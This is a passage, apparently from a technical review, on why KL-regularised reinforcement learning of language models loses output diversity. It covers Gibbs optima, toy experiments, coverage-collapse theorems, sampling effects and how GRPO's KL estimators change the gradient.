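$$J(\pi')-J(\pi) = (\mu'-\mu) - \beta\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_0)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big].$$

As $\beta$ shrinks, the second part fades, so any advantage in validity eventually outweighs any difference in closeness to the reference.

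He illustrates this with five outputs, three of them correct. One policy has a validity of 0.93 and nearly matches the filtered model, with a total variation distance of 0.07. Another has a validity of 0.98 but puts 88% of its probability on a single output, and its distance from the filtered model is 0.54. From his figures, this narrower policy scores higher once $\beta$ falls below about 0.064. The filtered model itself would beat both at a small enough $\beta$, so the comparison matters only if the policy class excludes it.

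We can work out how much diversity a gain in validity can buy. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the penalty into three parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(\mu)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(p)\big) + \mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+\|\,\pi_0^+) + (1-\mu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-\|\,\pi_0^-).$$

$p$ is the reference's validity, and $\mathrm{Bern}(\mu)$ is the distribution that gives "correct" with probability $\mu$ and "wrong" otherwise. The superscripts mark each policy conditioned on its answer being correct or wrong, so $\pi_0^+$ is the filtered model. Narrowing among correct answers affects the score only through the middle term, which the objective multiplies by $\beta$.

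Suppose a policy is nearly always right but produces only some of the filtered model's answers, which together hold a fraction $s$ of that model's probability mass, and keeps their relative proportions. The middle term is then about $\log(1/s)$. One extra percentage point of validity offsets losing about a tenth of the filtered model's probability mass at $\beta = 0.1$, and losing all but about 1/22,000 of it at $\beta = 0.001$.

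This trade-off doesn't arise if a model class can raise validity without narrowing, so Dymetman's argument also depends on the claim that narrow policies are easier for language models to represent than diverse ones. A model only has to give high probability to the right token at each position to produce one correct output, but to match the filtered model it has to get the proportions right at every point where correct outputs diverge. He describes the resulting collapse as a qualitative prediction rather than a formal guarantee, and tests it on a very small model.

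### An experiment with three-token sequences

The experiment uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences are correct. In the reference, each token depends on all the tokens before it, with randomly chosen logits, and about 35% of the sequences sampled from it are correct. The trained policy is a *bigram* model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. Its last token can therefore depend on the first only through the middle one, so the policy cannot represent the filtered model.

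Dymetman trained this policy by gradient ascent for 8,000 steps at each of several values of $\beta$. He calculated the objective and its gradient exactly by listing all 27 sequences, so the results have no sampling noise. The table shows the results for one reference. The last column is the probability of the sequence 0,0,0 under the Gibbs optimum, worked out from his figures.

| $\beta$ | Entropy of trained policy | Most likely sequences under trained policy | 0,0,0 under the Gibbs optimum |
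|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 0,0,0 at 37%, the rest widely spread | 26% |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0,0,0 at 63%; 1,1,1 at 20%; 2,2,2 at 14% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0,0,0 at 97% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0,0,0 at 99.3% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0,0,0 at 99.6% | 33% |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. At $\beta = 0.2$, the trained policy produces valid outputs at least 97% of the time and still uses three sequences. Lowering $\beta$ further raises validity by at most three percentage points and eliminates two of those sequences.

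The pattern held when Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random references, whose validity ranged from 0.25 to 0.42. At $\beta = 0.02$, the trained policies averaged 0.996 in validity, 0.23 in entropy, and 0.70 in total variation distance from the filtered model. He then searched the same bigram class, with 200 restarts, for the policy closest to the filtered model, and found an average distance of 0.36. The class therefore contains policies much closer to the filtered model than those training produced.

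However, a policy can be close to the filtered model and still be of little use to a developer who wants correct answers. Dymetman also computed the bigram policy with the smallest forward KL divergence from the filtered model, and its mean validity was only 0.43. Like the wide bell curve, this policy covers the target by putting a lot of probability where the target has none.

The bigram class does limit diversity, but not as severely as the table suggests. In a bigram policy that is always right, the middle token has to determine the last token, and the first token has to match it. Such a policy can therefore produce at most one sequence for each middle token, or three in all, but it can mix those three in any proportions. One option is to produce 0,0,0, 1,1,1 and 2,2,2 in the reference's proportions. This policy has an entropy of about 0.9 and scores higher than always producing 0,0,0,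 because both are always right and the mixture is closer to the reference. (A softmax policy can only approach this limit.)

The restriction to bigrams thus explains why a fully correct policy drops from nine sequences to three, but not why it drops further to one. At $\beta = 0.01$, the mixture scores only about 0.004 higher than the policy that training found, and gradient ascent failed to reach the mixture.

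Dymetman also trained a full *trigram* policy, in which the last token can depend on both earlier ones, so that the policy could represent the filtered model. The policy still collapsed when he trained it from the reference with a small $\beta$, but it collapsed much less when he started from a policy already trained at a moderate $\beta$. So the path of training can cause collapse even when the policy class contains the target.

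### Can a large transformer represent the filtered model?

The transformers used in current language models can attend to every earlier token, so they could easily check whether the last token matches the first. The limitation in the bigram experiment therefore does not directly apply to them, but real tasks may still have optimal policies that a transformer cannot represent.

A model that writes one token at a time has to anticipate whether each choice will lead to a correct answer. If $V(x)$ is the chance that the reference finishes correctly after writing the text $x$, the filtered model chooses the next token $t$ with probability

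$$\pi_0(t\mid x)\,\frac{V(x,t)}{V(x)}.$$

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) uses an example in which an output is correct if it avoids the word "bad". Suppose the reference starts with A or B equally often, and "bad" follows A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The filtered model then starts with A only 10% of the time, whereas blocking "bad" whenever it comes up would leave A at 50%. To match the filtered model's proportions, a model has to account for the risk of a later "bad" when it chooses the first token.

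For a mathematics problem, $V$ is the chance that the reference will complete a half-written solution correctly. This can be very hard to compute, and Kim and colleagues prove that it is sometimes infeasible. They assume that P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. They construct a reference and a checker that both run quickly, but no fast token-by-token model can match the resulting filtered model. The reference writes a hard problem followed by a proposed solution, and the checker tests the solution, so the filtered model writes only problems that have solutions. A fast model that matched it would give a fast way to tell whether any given problem has a solution, which the conjecture rules out.

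This theorem is a worst-case result about matching the filtered distribution exactly. Kim and colleagues stress that a model can still approximate that distribution, and the approximation could be very good on ordinary tasks. The proof also depends on whether a problem has exactly zero probability, which never happens at the Gibbs optimum for a positive $\beta$. However, *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites a 2021 result by Lin and colleagues that some next-token probabilities are NP-hard even to approximate, though it notes that transformers can express more when they write out intermediate steps.

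The limit applies only to models that must fix each token as they generate it. It is still possible to sample exactly from the filtered model by drawing outputs from the reference until one passes the checker. Kim and colleagues note that this takes a lot of compute when the reference rarely produces a correct output.

Experiments on real networks give mixed evidence. Go and colleagues trained language models towards known targets using four divergences, which produced different trade-offs between alignment and diversity. The differences persisted as the models grew from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They should have disappeared if the larger models could represent the targets and training had found the best weights. Either condition could have failed, since Go and colleagues point out that some divergences may be easier to optimise than others. Their largest model is also small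 by current standards.

In other experiments, the network could represent more diversity than it showed after ordinary training. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, for a random choice between 1 and 2, and rewarded both answers equally. With a standard KL penalty, all but one of their runs collapsed to a single number. When they changed the reward to favour an even split, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. Since the network could represent a nearly even split, a restricted policy class cannot explain the collapse. But choosing between two single-token answers is about the easiest case, so the result tells us little about long solutions.

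*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from longer answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems and penalised only changes in the distribution of correct answers, leaving the model free to abandon wrong ones. This preserved the variety of correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty did, with higher accuracy. The network could therefore represent a better policy than the one the ordinary penalty produced. Some variety still disappeared, which they attribute to shared weights linking the probabilities of different outputs. That would be a limit of the policy class, but variety could also disappear because training stopped short of the best weights.

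## How training can collapse before it reaches the optimum

A policy that can represent the Gibbs optimum may still lose diversity before reaching it. This effect can be isolated by giving every output its own adjustable logit, so that the architecture rules nothing out, and computing every gradient exactly, so that there is no sampling noise. The policy is then trained by plain gradient ascent on the logits, a method known as softmax policy gradient or REINFORCE. GRPO builds on this method.

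### One exact step

With a KL penalty, the policy gradient treats each output as if its reward were

$$Q(y) = R(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The gradient for the logit of output $y$ is $\pi(y)\big(Q(y)-\bar Q\big)$, where $\bar Q$ is the average of $Q$ under the policy. Each step adds this gradient, multiplied by the learning rate $\alpha$, to the logit.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0, and training starts from the reference. The table shows one step with a learning rate of 1.

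| Response | Probability before | Advantage | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best (reward 1) | 0.2 | 0.135 | +0.0270 | 0.1976 |
| Runner-up (reward 0.95) | 0.7 | 0.085 | +0.0595 | 0.7143 |
| Wrong (reward 0) | 0.1 | −0.865 | −0.0865 | 0.0882 |

Expected reward rises from 0.865 to 0.876, but the best response becomes less likely. Although the best response has a larger advantage than the runner-up, the runner-up is 3.5 times as likely, so its logit rises more. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so a response gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average rise under the policy, which here is about 0.038.

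The KL penalty has no effect on this step, however large $\beta$ is, because the policy equals the reference. The ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ is 1 for every response, so its logarithm is zero and $Q$ equals $R$. Equivalently, the KL divergence is at its minimum, so its slope is zero.

Without a penalty, the best response loses probability for about 20 steps, falling to about 0.18, and then recovers. The penalty would change little over this stretch. At the lowest point, with $\beta = 0.01$, it would add only 0.0023 to the best response's lead of 0.05 over the runner-up. Yet the Gibbs optimum for that $\beta$ gives the best response a probability of 0.98, so training at first moves away from the optimum.

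### Equally good answers also drift apart

On the prime-number prompt, "13" is four times as likely as "19" under both the reference policy and the Gibbs optimum. Exact gradient ascent on reward alone does not preserve this ratio. The ratio rises to about 13 to 1 by the time the probability of the wrong answer "15" has fallen from 20% to 1%, and to about 40 to 1 when that probability reaches 0.1%.

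A small penalty would take some time to stop this drift. When the error rate reaches 0.1%, the reward still pushes "13" and "19" apart about 3.5 times as strongly as a penalty with $\beta = 0.001$ would pull them together. If training stopped there, the policy would be much less varied than the optimum, even though the objective was harmless and the gradients were exact.

Sinha and colleagues describe this process as a feedback loop with a point of no return, in which the ratio between outcomes grows exponentially and the initial pushes determine which outcome wins. These claims are too strong. The ratio between the two right answers grows only because the policy still gives a wrong one. If every output earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and the policy would not change. As wrong answers become rarer, the push weakens, so each tenfold reduction in the error rate takes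 roughly ten times as many steps. The initial pushes also don't always determine the winner. In the three-response example, the runner-up gets the larger push at first, but the best response later overtakes it.

### When the detour becomes exponentially long

The dip from 0.2 to 0.18 is harmless, but other cases are much worse. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues, who proposed the coverage measure, construct a case where the probability of the best response falls almost to zero before it recovers. They call this *coverage collapse*.

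The example has one prompt and a target accuracy $\varepsilon$ of at most 1/64. The best response has reward 1 and a reference probability of 1/6. The second-best response has reward $1-3\varepsilon$ and a reference probability of 1/3. At least $1/\varepsilon$ wrong responses, each with reward 0, share the remaining probability of 1/2 equally. Coverage, the reciprocal of the best response's probability, therefore starts at 6.

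Training starts from the reference and uses exact gradients, a separate logit for each response, a fixed learning rate of at most 1/5, and any KL strength, including zero. Suppose that from step $T$ onwards, the expected reward stays within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. Huang and colleagues prove that at some earlier step, coverage was between $\tfrac17 e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$ and $3e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$, and that

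$$T \ge \frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

Expected reward rises throughout the phase in which coverage gets worse, so a developer watching the reward would see only improvement.

For training without a penalty, they prove a stronger bound on the number of steps, whose main factor is $e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}$. The next table gives the values of both bounds at the largest learning rate the theorem allows.

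| Target $\varepsilon$ | Worst coverage is at least | Steps needed, any KL strength | Steps needed, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 | at least 1 | at least 16 |
| 0.001 | 390 | at least 680 | at least $4\times10^{25}$ |
| 0.0001 | $10^{10}$ | at least $6\times10^{10}$ | at least $9\times10^{269}$ |

The theorem guarantees almost nothing for a target of 0.01, because coverage is already 6 at the start. The exponential growth matters only when the developer wants to get extremely close to the maximum. These are lower bounds, so the true numbers may be larger.

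Huang and colleagues also ran a modified version of the example to show the effect at a more ordinary target. They set the runner-up's reward to 0.8 and the best response's reference probability to 1/16, used 100 wrong responses, and chose a $\beta$ of about 0.042. At the fastest of the three learning rates they tried, the expected reward first came within 0.01 of the maximum after 7,364 steps. Periodically replacing the reference with the current policy cut this to 520 steps in their best setting.

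### Why the penalty pulls back too late

The theorem covers every KL strength, but a strong penalty satisfies it only because training then never meets the target. In the constructed example, Huang and colleagues show that the expected reward can stay within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum only if

$$\beta \le \frac{3\varepsilon}{\log 4} \approx 2.2\,\varepsilon.$$

At the largest $\beta$ this allows, the Gibbs optimum makes the best response about twice as likely as the second-best. That optimum is not collapsed, but a penalty this weak does little to keep the policy from collapsing during training.

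Early in training, the wrong responses lose probability, and nearly all of it goes to the runner-up. The best response gets only a small push because it starts out less likely. That push weakens as the response's probability falls, and the probability shrinks almost as fast as that of the wrong responses. In the proof, the best response starts out a third as likely as all the wrong responses combined. When the collapse phase ends, it is still at most about four times as likely as they are, and both have become exponentially rare.

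The penalty opposes this, but its pull depends on the logarithm of how far the best response has fallen. Once the wrong responses have shrunk by a factor of $e^\ell$ relative to the runner-up, the penalty adds at most about $\beta\ell$ to the best response's lead. Over the whole fall, this adds up to about $\beta\ell^2/2$, which matters only when $\ell$ is of order $1/\sqrt\beta$. By then the best response has shrunk by a factor of about $e^{1/\sqrt\beta}$. Since $\beta$ must be of order $\varepsilon$, this explains the $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ in the theorem. Without a penalty, only the reward gap of $3\varepsilon$ helps the best response, and its total effect is about $3\varepsilon\ell$. The fall can therefore continue until $\ell$ is of order $1/\varepsilon$, which explains the much larger numbers in the last column of the table.

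Recovery is slow because the gradient for the best response's logit is still multiplied by that response's probability. If the runner-up is a billion times as likely as the best response, a few hundred steps barely change the ratio of their probabilities. Huang and colleagues show that each step reduces this ratio by at most about $18\,\alpha\varepsilon$ times a logarithmic factor, so the number of steps needed is roughly proportional to the starting ratio.

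This is a worst-case construction, and the loss of reward is small. While the best response is missing, the policy almost always gives the second-best one and receives a reward of about $1-3\varepsilon$, or 0.997 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. The loss of diversity is much larger. Two responses with nearly equal rewards had odds of 2 to 1 under the reference policy, but midway through training one of them has almost disappeared, even though the penalty is still in place.

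The example also needs a runner-up slightly worse than the best response, which a graded reward can easily produce. Right-or-wrong rewards on a single prompt cannot produce coverage collapse if the gradients are exact and the steps are sufficiently small. With these rewards, the probability of giving a best response equals the expected reward. The penalised objective starts at the reference's expected reward, since the KL term is zero there, and it never falls. Because the penalty only subtracts, the expected reward is never below the objective, so the probability of a best response cannot drop below its starting value. Individual right answers can still become rare, as "19" does.

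### Proofs of fast convergence

Other researchers have proved that policy gradient with entropy regularisation converges linearly. The factor by which each step shrinks the distance to the optimum can be extremely close to 1, so this result is compatible with an exponentially long detour.

Huang and colleagues prove a version of linear convergence themselves, as a step towards their theorem. Let $s(y)$ be the difference between an output's current logit and its logit at the Gibbs optimum. If $\alpha\beta\le 1$, one step of exact gradient ascent gives

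$$s_{\text{new}}(y) = \big(1-\alpha\beta\,\pi(y)\big)\,s(y) + \alpha\beta\,\pi(y)\,\bar s,$$

where $\bar s$ is the policy's average of $s$. Every error therefore moves towards the same average, and the spread between the largest and smallest errors shrinks. If no output's probability ever falls below $m$, the spread shrinks by a factor of at least $1-\alpha\beta m$ at every step.

This proves convergence for any $\beta$ above zero that satisfies the step-size condition. It also gives a lower bound on $m$. When training starts from the reference, the initial spread is $\Delta/\beta$, where $\Delta$ is the reward range. Since the spread never grows, every output keeps a probability of at least $e^{-\Delta/\beta}\pi^*(y)$. This bound is positive, but it falls exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks, and the guaranteed convergence speed falls with it.

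The next table applies this guarantee to the three-response example with a learning rate of 1. *Natural policy gradient* rescales the ordinary gradient, which cancels the factor of $\pi(y)$ when each output has its own logit.

| $\beta$ | Steps guaranteed to halve the error, ordinary gradient | Steps to halve it, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 640 | 1 |
| 0.1 | $2\times10^{10}$ | 7 |

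Ordinary gradient ascent may converge much faster than its guaranteed rate, especially in expected reward, because the errors that shrink most slowly can be on wrong responses that hardly ever occur. But a proof with such constants does not rule out the detour that Huang and colleagues construct.

Existing convergence guarantees often depend on similar quantities. In their survey of earlier work, Huang and colleagues note that some bounds, including one by Mei and colleagues (2020), depend on how small the probability of an optimal action becomes during training. The proofs typically show that

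$$J^* - J(\pi) \;\le\; C\,\max_y\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\;\big\|\nabla J(\pi)\big\|,$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $J^*$ is its maximum, $\pi^*$ here is a reward-maximising policy, and $C$ is a constant. If the best response is very rare, the ratio is huge, so the gradient can be nearly zero while the policy is still far from the maximum.

Some analyses avoid the problem by starting from a uniform policy. When training uses reward alone and all responses start equally likely, the response with the largest advantage also gets the largest increase in probability, so it never falls behind the others. A language model does not start from a uniform policy, because pretraining makes some responses far more likely than others. Mei and colleagues also proved that a poor start can keep ordinary policy gradient near a bad response for a number of steps inversely proportional to the best response's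 initial probability. Huang and colleagues proved that exponential delay can occur even from a good start.

*Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen and colleagues, 2022) proves fast convergence for the natural gradient, but the proof does not carry over to ordinary gradient ascent. In the single-prompt case, each natural-gradient step changes a logit by $\alpha\big(Q(y)-\bar Q\big)$, so the spread of errors is multiplied by exactly $1-\alpha\beta$, however rare any output is. On the three-response example, the first natural-gradient step raises the best response's probability from 0.2 to 0.222, whereas the ordinary step lowers it.

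### What sampling adds

The gradients so far have been exact averages over all possible outputs, but real training estimates them from a small batch of sampled answers. For each sampled answer $y$, the estimate multiplies $Q(y)$ by the gradient of $\log\pi(y)$, called the score. The score's entry for the logit of $y$ is $1-\pi(y)$, and its entry for any other output $y'$ is $-\pi(y')$. If the policy gives the same answer almost every time, all these entries are close to zero when that answer is sampled, and so is the update.

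Many algorithms, including GRPO, also subtract a baseline such as the batch's average reward. If every answer in the batch is the same, they all have the same reward and the same value of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. When the KL penalty is part of the reward, subtracting the average therefore removes the penalty too. The update is then exactly zero for any $\beta$, so the penalty cannot restore a mode missing from the batch.

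Suppose the policy gives "13" with probability 0.996 and each of the other four answers with probability 0.001. About 97% of eight-sample batches contain only "13", and about 0.8% contain "19". When "19" does appear, it earns the same reward as "13", so its only advantage comes from the penalty and is about $5.5\beta$, or 0.0055 at $\beta = 0.001$.

Sampling does not weaken the penalty on average, at least when the baseline does not bias the estimate. The rare batches that contain "19" make up for the many that don't. But a training run has a limited number of batches, so it may never draw one of the rare ones. If a run samples 16 answers to the same prompt on each of 20 passes through the data, a mode with probability 0.001 has a 73% chance of never appearing. Training on other prompts might still bring the mode back, since a language model uses the same weights for all of them.

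A rare best response can also leave training without a signal from the reward. Huang and colleagues point out that with right-or-wrong rewards, the estimated reward gradient is zero unless the batch contains a correct answer. When coverage is poor, nearly every batch is therefore uninformative. Their theorem assumes exact gradients, so it does not cover this problem.

Sampling can create an imbalance that training on the exact gradient would not. Suppose two right answers each have probability 0.5 and training uses no baseline. The exact reward gradient is zero, but each sampled update reinforces whichever answer came up. Although these updates cancel on average, the policy can drift towards one answer by chance over a finite run. Once the other answer is rare, training seldom samples it, so the policy changes more slowly and may stay unbalanced for a long time. Subtracting the average reward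 stops this drift when both answers earn the same reward, but it does not restore an answer that has already become rare.

### Theorems about whole strategies

Giving each output its own logit leaves out how shared weights link the probabilities of similar solutions. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) try to include this effect in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* by studying groups of solutions that they call strategies.

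Huang, Xu and Li start from a first-order estimate that reinforcing one solution changes another's log-probability in proportion to the dot product of their scores, now taken with respect to the model's weights. Two solutions belong to the same strategy if training on one reinforces the other and both respond in nearly the same way to training on the rest. The formal definition also requires them to have the same set of close neighbours, so that the groups do not overlap. To check that these groups correspond to methods people would recognise, they used a language model to label the methods in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's correct solutions to mathematics problems. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different methods.

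Their first theorem concerns GRPO and two variants of it, DAPO and GSPO. They prove that after a short initial period, one strategy holds at least $1-\zeta$ of the probability on a test prompt, with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\zeta$ and $\delta$ can be small. The result requires the following conditions:

- The training and test prompts are large independent samples from the same distribution.
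- Training refreshes the old policy, from which these algorithms measure each update, at every step.
- Test accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1 until step $1/\alpha$.
- The learning rate $\alpha$, the clipping ratio $\epsilon_{\text{clip}}$ (which limits how much an update can change a probability) and the solution length $L$ satisfy $\alpha \ll \epsilon_{\text{clip}} < 1 \ll L \ll 1/\alpha \ll L^3$.

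A learning rate of one in a million and solutions of 1,000 tokens satisfy the last condition. The theorem then implies that one strategy dominates after far fewer than 1,000 steps and remains dominant until step one million. This result is much broader than the coverage-collapse theorem, which only shows that a bad case exists. It also conflicts with the intuition from small examples. GRPO with a KL penalty kept both rewarded regions in the toy problem of Nicolicioiu and colleagues, although that problem had single actions rather than long solutions, so the theorem does not cover it.

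Huang, Xu and Li then argue that a model needs many strategies to remain accurate. If $N$ is the number of test prompts, $P$ is the accuracy and $k_0$ is the smallest number of initial strategies on any prompt, their second theorem gives a lower bound on the total number of usable strategies that grows like

$$k_0\,N^{P-\gamma}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is an upper bound on how often a solution to one prompt gives the right answer to another. The theorem assumes that $\gamma$ is small, an assumption that would fail on a multiple-choice test where many prompts share the answer "B". It also assumes that every strategy starts with at least some fixed probability, and it applies only while the number of training steps is far smaller than the number of tokens in a solution.

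The two theorems together are meant to explain sudden drops in accuracy. On this account, training reduces the number of strategies until too few remain to support the accuracy, which must then fall. This does not clearly follow, because a model that always uses one reliable method for each prompt can answer every prompt correctly, just as a policy that always says "13" is always right. The bound also appears to allow this. With 500 prompts, four initial strategies per prompt, 70% accuracy and a negligible $\gamma$, the formula requires about 310 strategies, before applying an unspecified constant. One strategy per prompt would give 500, if strategies for different prompts count separately.

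Huang, Xu and Li report that models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters all satisfy the bound. They used $k_0 = 4$, the smallest number of methods that a language model listed for any of 1,000 problems. They call this choice conservative, but a smaller $k_0$ lowers the bound and makes it easier to satisfy, so their result is weak evidence that the bound explains anything.

Their third theorem adds a regularisation penalty for moving away from a reference distribution that gives every strategy a positive probability. It treats each strategy as a single option with a fixed reward. The penalty can be KL divergence or Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and never exceeds $\log 2$. For any $\epsilon > 0$, the optimum gives the best strategy a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ if the reward gap between it and the next best strategy is large enough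 relative to the penalty weight $\beta$.

For KL, this follows from the Gibbs formula. If the best strategy has a reference probability of 0.25, a reward gap of $5.7\beta$ is enough to raise it to 99%. For Jensen–Shannon, always using the best strategy incurs a penalty of at most $\beta\log 2$, so the optimum's expected reward is at most $\beta\log 2$ below the maximum. If the reward gap is $\Delta_R$, the other strategies together therefore have probability at most $\beta\log 2/\Delta_R$. The theorem does not apply when the best strategies tie, because the reward gap is then zero.

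This third result could still matter in RLVR, because strategies can have different success rates even when each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose one method solves a problem 90% of the time, another solves it 80% of the time, and the reference uses them equally often. If a strategy's reward is its success rate, the gap is 0.1, and at $\beta = 0.001$ the strategy-level optimum favours the first method by a factor of $e^{100}$. The Gibbs optimum over individual solutions favours it by only 9 to 8, because it can exclude wrong solutions while keeping correct ones from both methods. The strategy-level calculation is realistic only if training cannot separate correct solutions from wrong ones that use the same method. The definition of a strategy comes close to assuming this, since it groups solutions whose probabilities rise and fall together.

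## The KL and entropy terms as language-model training implements them

The results so far assume that training follows the gradient of the objective as written. In practice, developers estimate the KL divergence from samples, often using the gradient of a different penalty, and add clipping and other steps that aren't in the objective. These choices affect both the policy that training moves toward and how much variety is lost along the way.

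### Estimating the KL penalty from samples

An exact KL divergence over whole responses is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens. Developers instead sample responses from the policy, compare each token's probability under the policy and the reference, and average the results. They mostly choose among three estimators from a blog post by John Schulman. With $r = \pi_0(y)/\pi(y)$, these are

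$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

The average of $k_1$ over the policy's samples is the reverse KL, though single values can be negative. $k_2$ is never negative, but its average does not equal the reverse KL. $k_3$ is $k_1$ plus $r-1$. The added term averages to zero under the policy, so the average of $k_3$ is also the reverse KL, and $k_3$ is never negative.

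The table applies them to the policy that says "13" with probability 0.996 and gives each other answer a probability of 0.001.

| Estimator | Value when the sample is "13" | Value when the sample is "19" | Average (true KL is 0.889) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.91 | −4.6 | 0.889 |
| $k_2$ | 0.42 | 10.6 | 0.464 |
| $k_3$ | 0.31 | 94.4 | 0.889 |

Developers often prefer $k_3$ because it usually varies less between samples than $k_1$. In this example, $k_3$ varies far more than $k_1$ because about 65% of its average comes from four answers that together appear 0.4% of the time.

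### The gradient depends on where the estimate goes

Developers can subtract the KL estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the function that training minimises. Training treats the estimate as a fixed number in the reward but differentiates it in the loss. Early RLHF work subtracted it from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, moved the penalty into the loss to keep the advantage calculation simple, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the same design.

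An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. The policy affects the KL in two ways, because it determines which outputs appear in the sample and also enters the formula for each one. For any estimator $k$, the full gradient is therefore

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

Putting $k$ in the loss gives only the first term, and putting it in the reward gives only the second. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what this does to each estimator. For $k_3$ in the loss, $\nabla r = -r\,\nabla\log\pi$, so

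$$\nabla k_3 = \nabla\log\pi - r\,\nabla\log\pi.$$

The first part averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one. In the second part, multiplying by $\pi$ to take the average cancels the denominator of $r$:

$$-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r\,\nabla\log\pi] = -\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi).$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL (which Tang and Munos call "reverse"). On fresh samples, GRPO's penalty therefore moves the policy towards the forward-KL optimum instead of the Gibbs optimum. Tang and Munos confirmed this on a toy problem with 100 outputs, where the policy came closer to the forward-KL optimum as they used more samples per step. That optimum also has full support, so the full-support conclusion still holds, but the Gibbs formula and the calculations based on it no longer apply.

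Tang and Munos call this regularisation "completely incidental". Multiplying the $r-1$ term by any constant $\lambda$ leaves the estimator's average unchanged but multiplies its average gradient by $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the penalty has no effect on average, and at $\lambda = -1$ it would push the policy away from the reference, even though the estimator's average is still the KL.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the common placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The next table adds their results to the theory. Its second column gives the multiple of $\nabla\log\pi$ that the penalty adds to the update when the nearly collapsed policy samples "19". The multiple is in units of $\beta$, before any baseline, and a positive number makes "19" more likely.

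| Estimator and placement | Push on "19" | Average gradient | Training in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | +4.6 | reverse KL | stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | −1 | zero | unstable in several runs |
| $k_2$ in the loss | +4.6 | reverse KL | not tested |
| $k_3$ in the loss | +99 | forward KL | stable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | −94.4 | reverse KL minus forward KL | accuracy collapsed |

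The last row is the worst case for diversity. $k_3$ is large for an answer that the policy has nearly stopped giving, so subtracting it from the reward penalises "19" for being rare. Minimising reverse KL minus forward KL rewards the policy for increasing forward KL, which grows without limit as any answer's probability approaches zero. The objective therefore has no maximum, even though the logged KL values are right on average. Shah and colleagues saw accuracy collapse partly or completely at every $\beta$ they tried, from 0.05 to 1, and attribute this to the estimator's bias and variance.

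Putting $k_1$ in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, led to better accuracy than putting $k_3$ in the loss, the other stable placement. For Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. The Qwen policy trained with $k_1$ in the reward also had lower entropy and a higher forward KL from the reference, but Shah and colleagues say that these two measurements do not explain the difference in accuracy.

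The direction of the KL matters little while the policy stays close to the reference, because the two divergences are then nearly equal. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with $\beta = 0.001$ and found that both gradients gave similar reward at a given KL. They suspect that the results would differ with longer training. When they trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, the two models started much further apart, and using $k_3$ in the loss did little to reduce the reverse KL.

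### Long responses, reused samples and rescaled rewards

The forward-KL result is exact when an answer is a single choice. For longer responses, GRPO applies $k_3$ separately to each token. Tang and Munos show that the average gradient then compares the two models' next-token probabilities after text generated by the policy, whereas a true forward KL over whole responses would compare them after text generated by the reference. The token-level gradient also leaves out the effect of early tokens on later penalties, and it does not match the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

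Suppose the policy stops writing the opening line of a classical geometric construction. The token-level penalty still penalises the choice to avoid that line, but it no longer helps preserve the different ways of finishing the construction, because the policy never reaches them. A forward KL over whole responses would still penalise losing them.

Developers also usually take several update steps on each batch, so most updates use samples from a slightly older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that these samples need a weight $w = \pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which GRPO's penalty omits. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, describes a version of GRPO that includes this weight.

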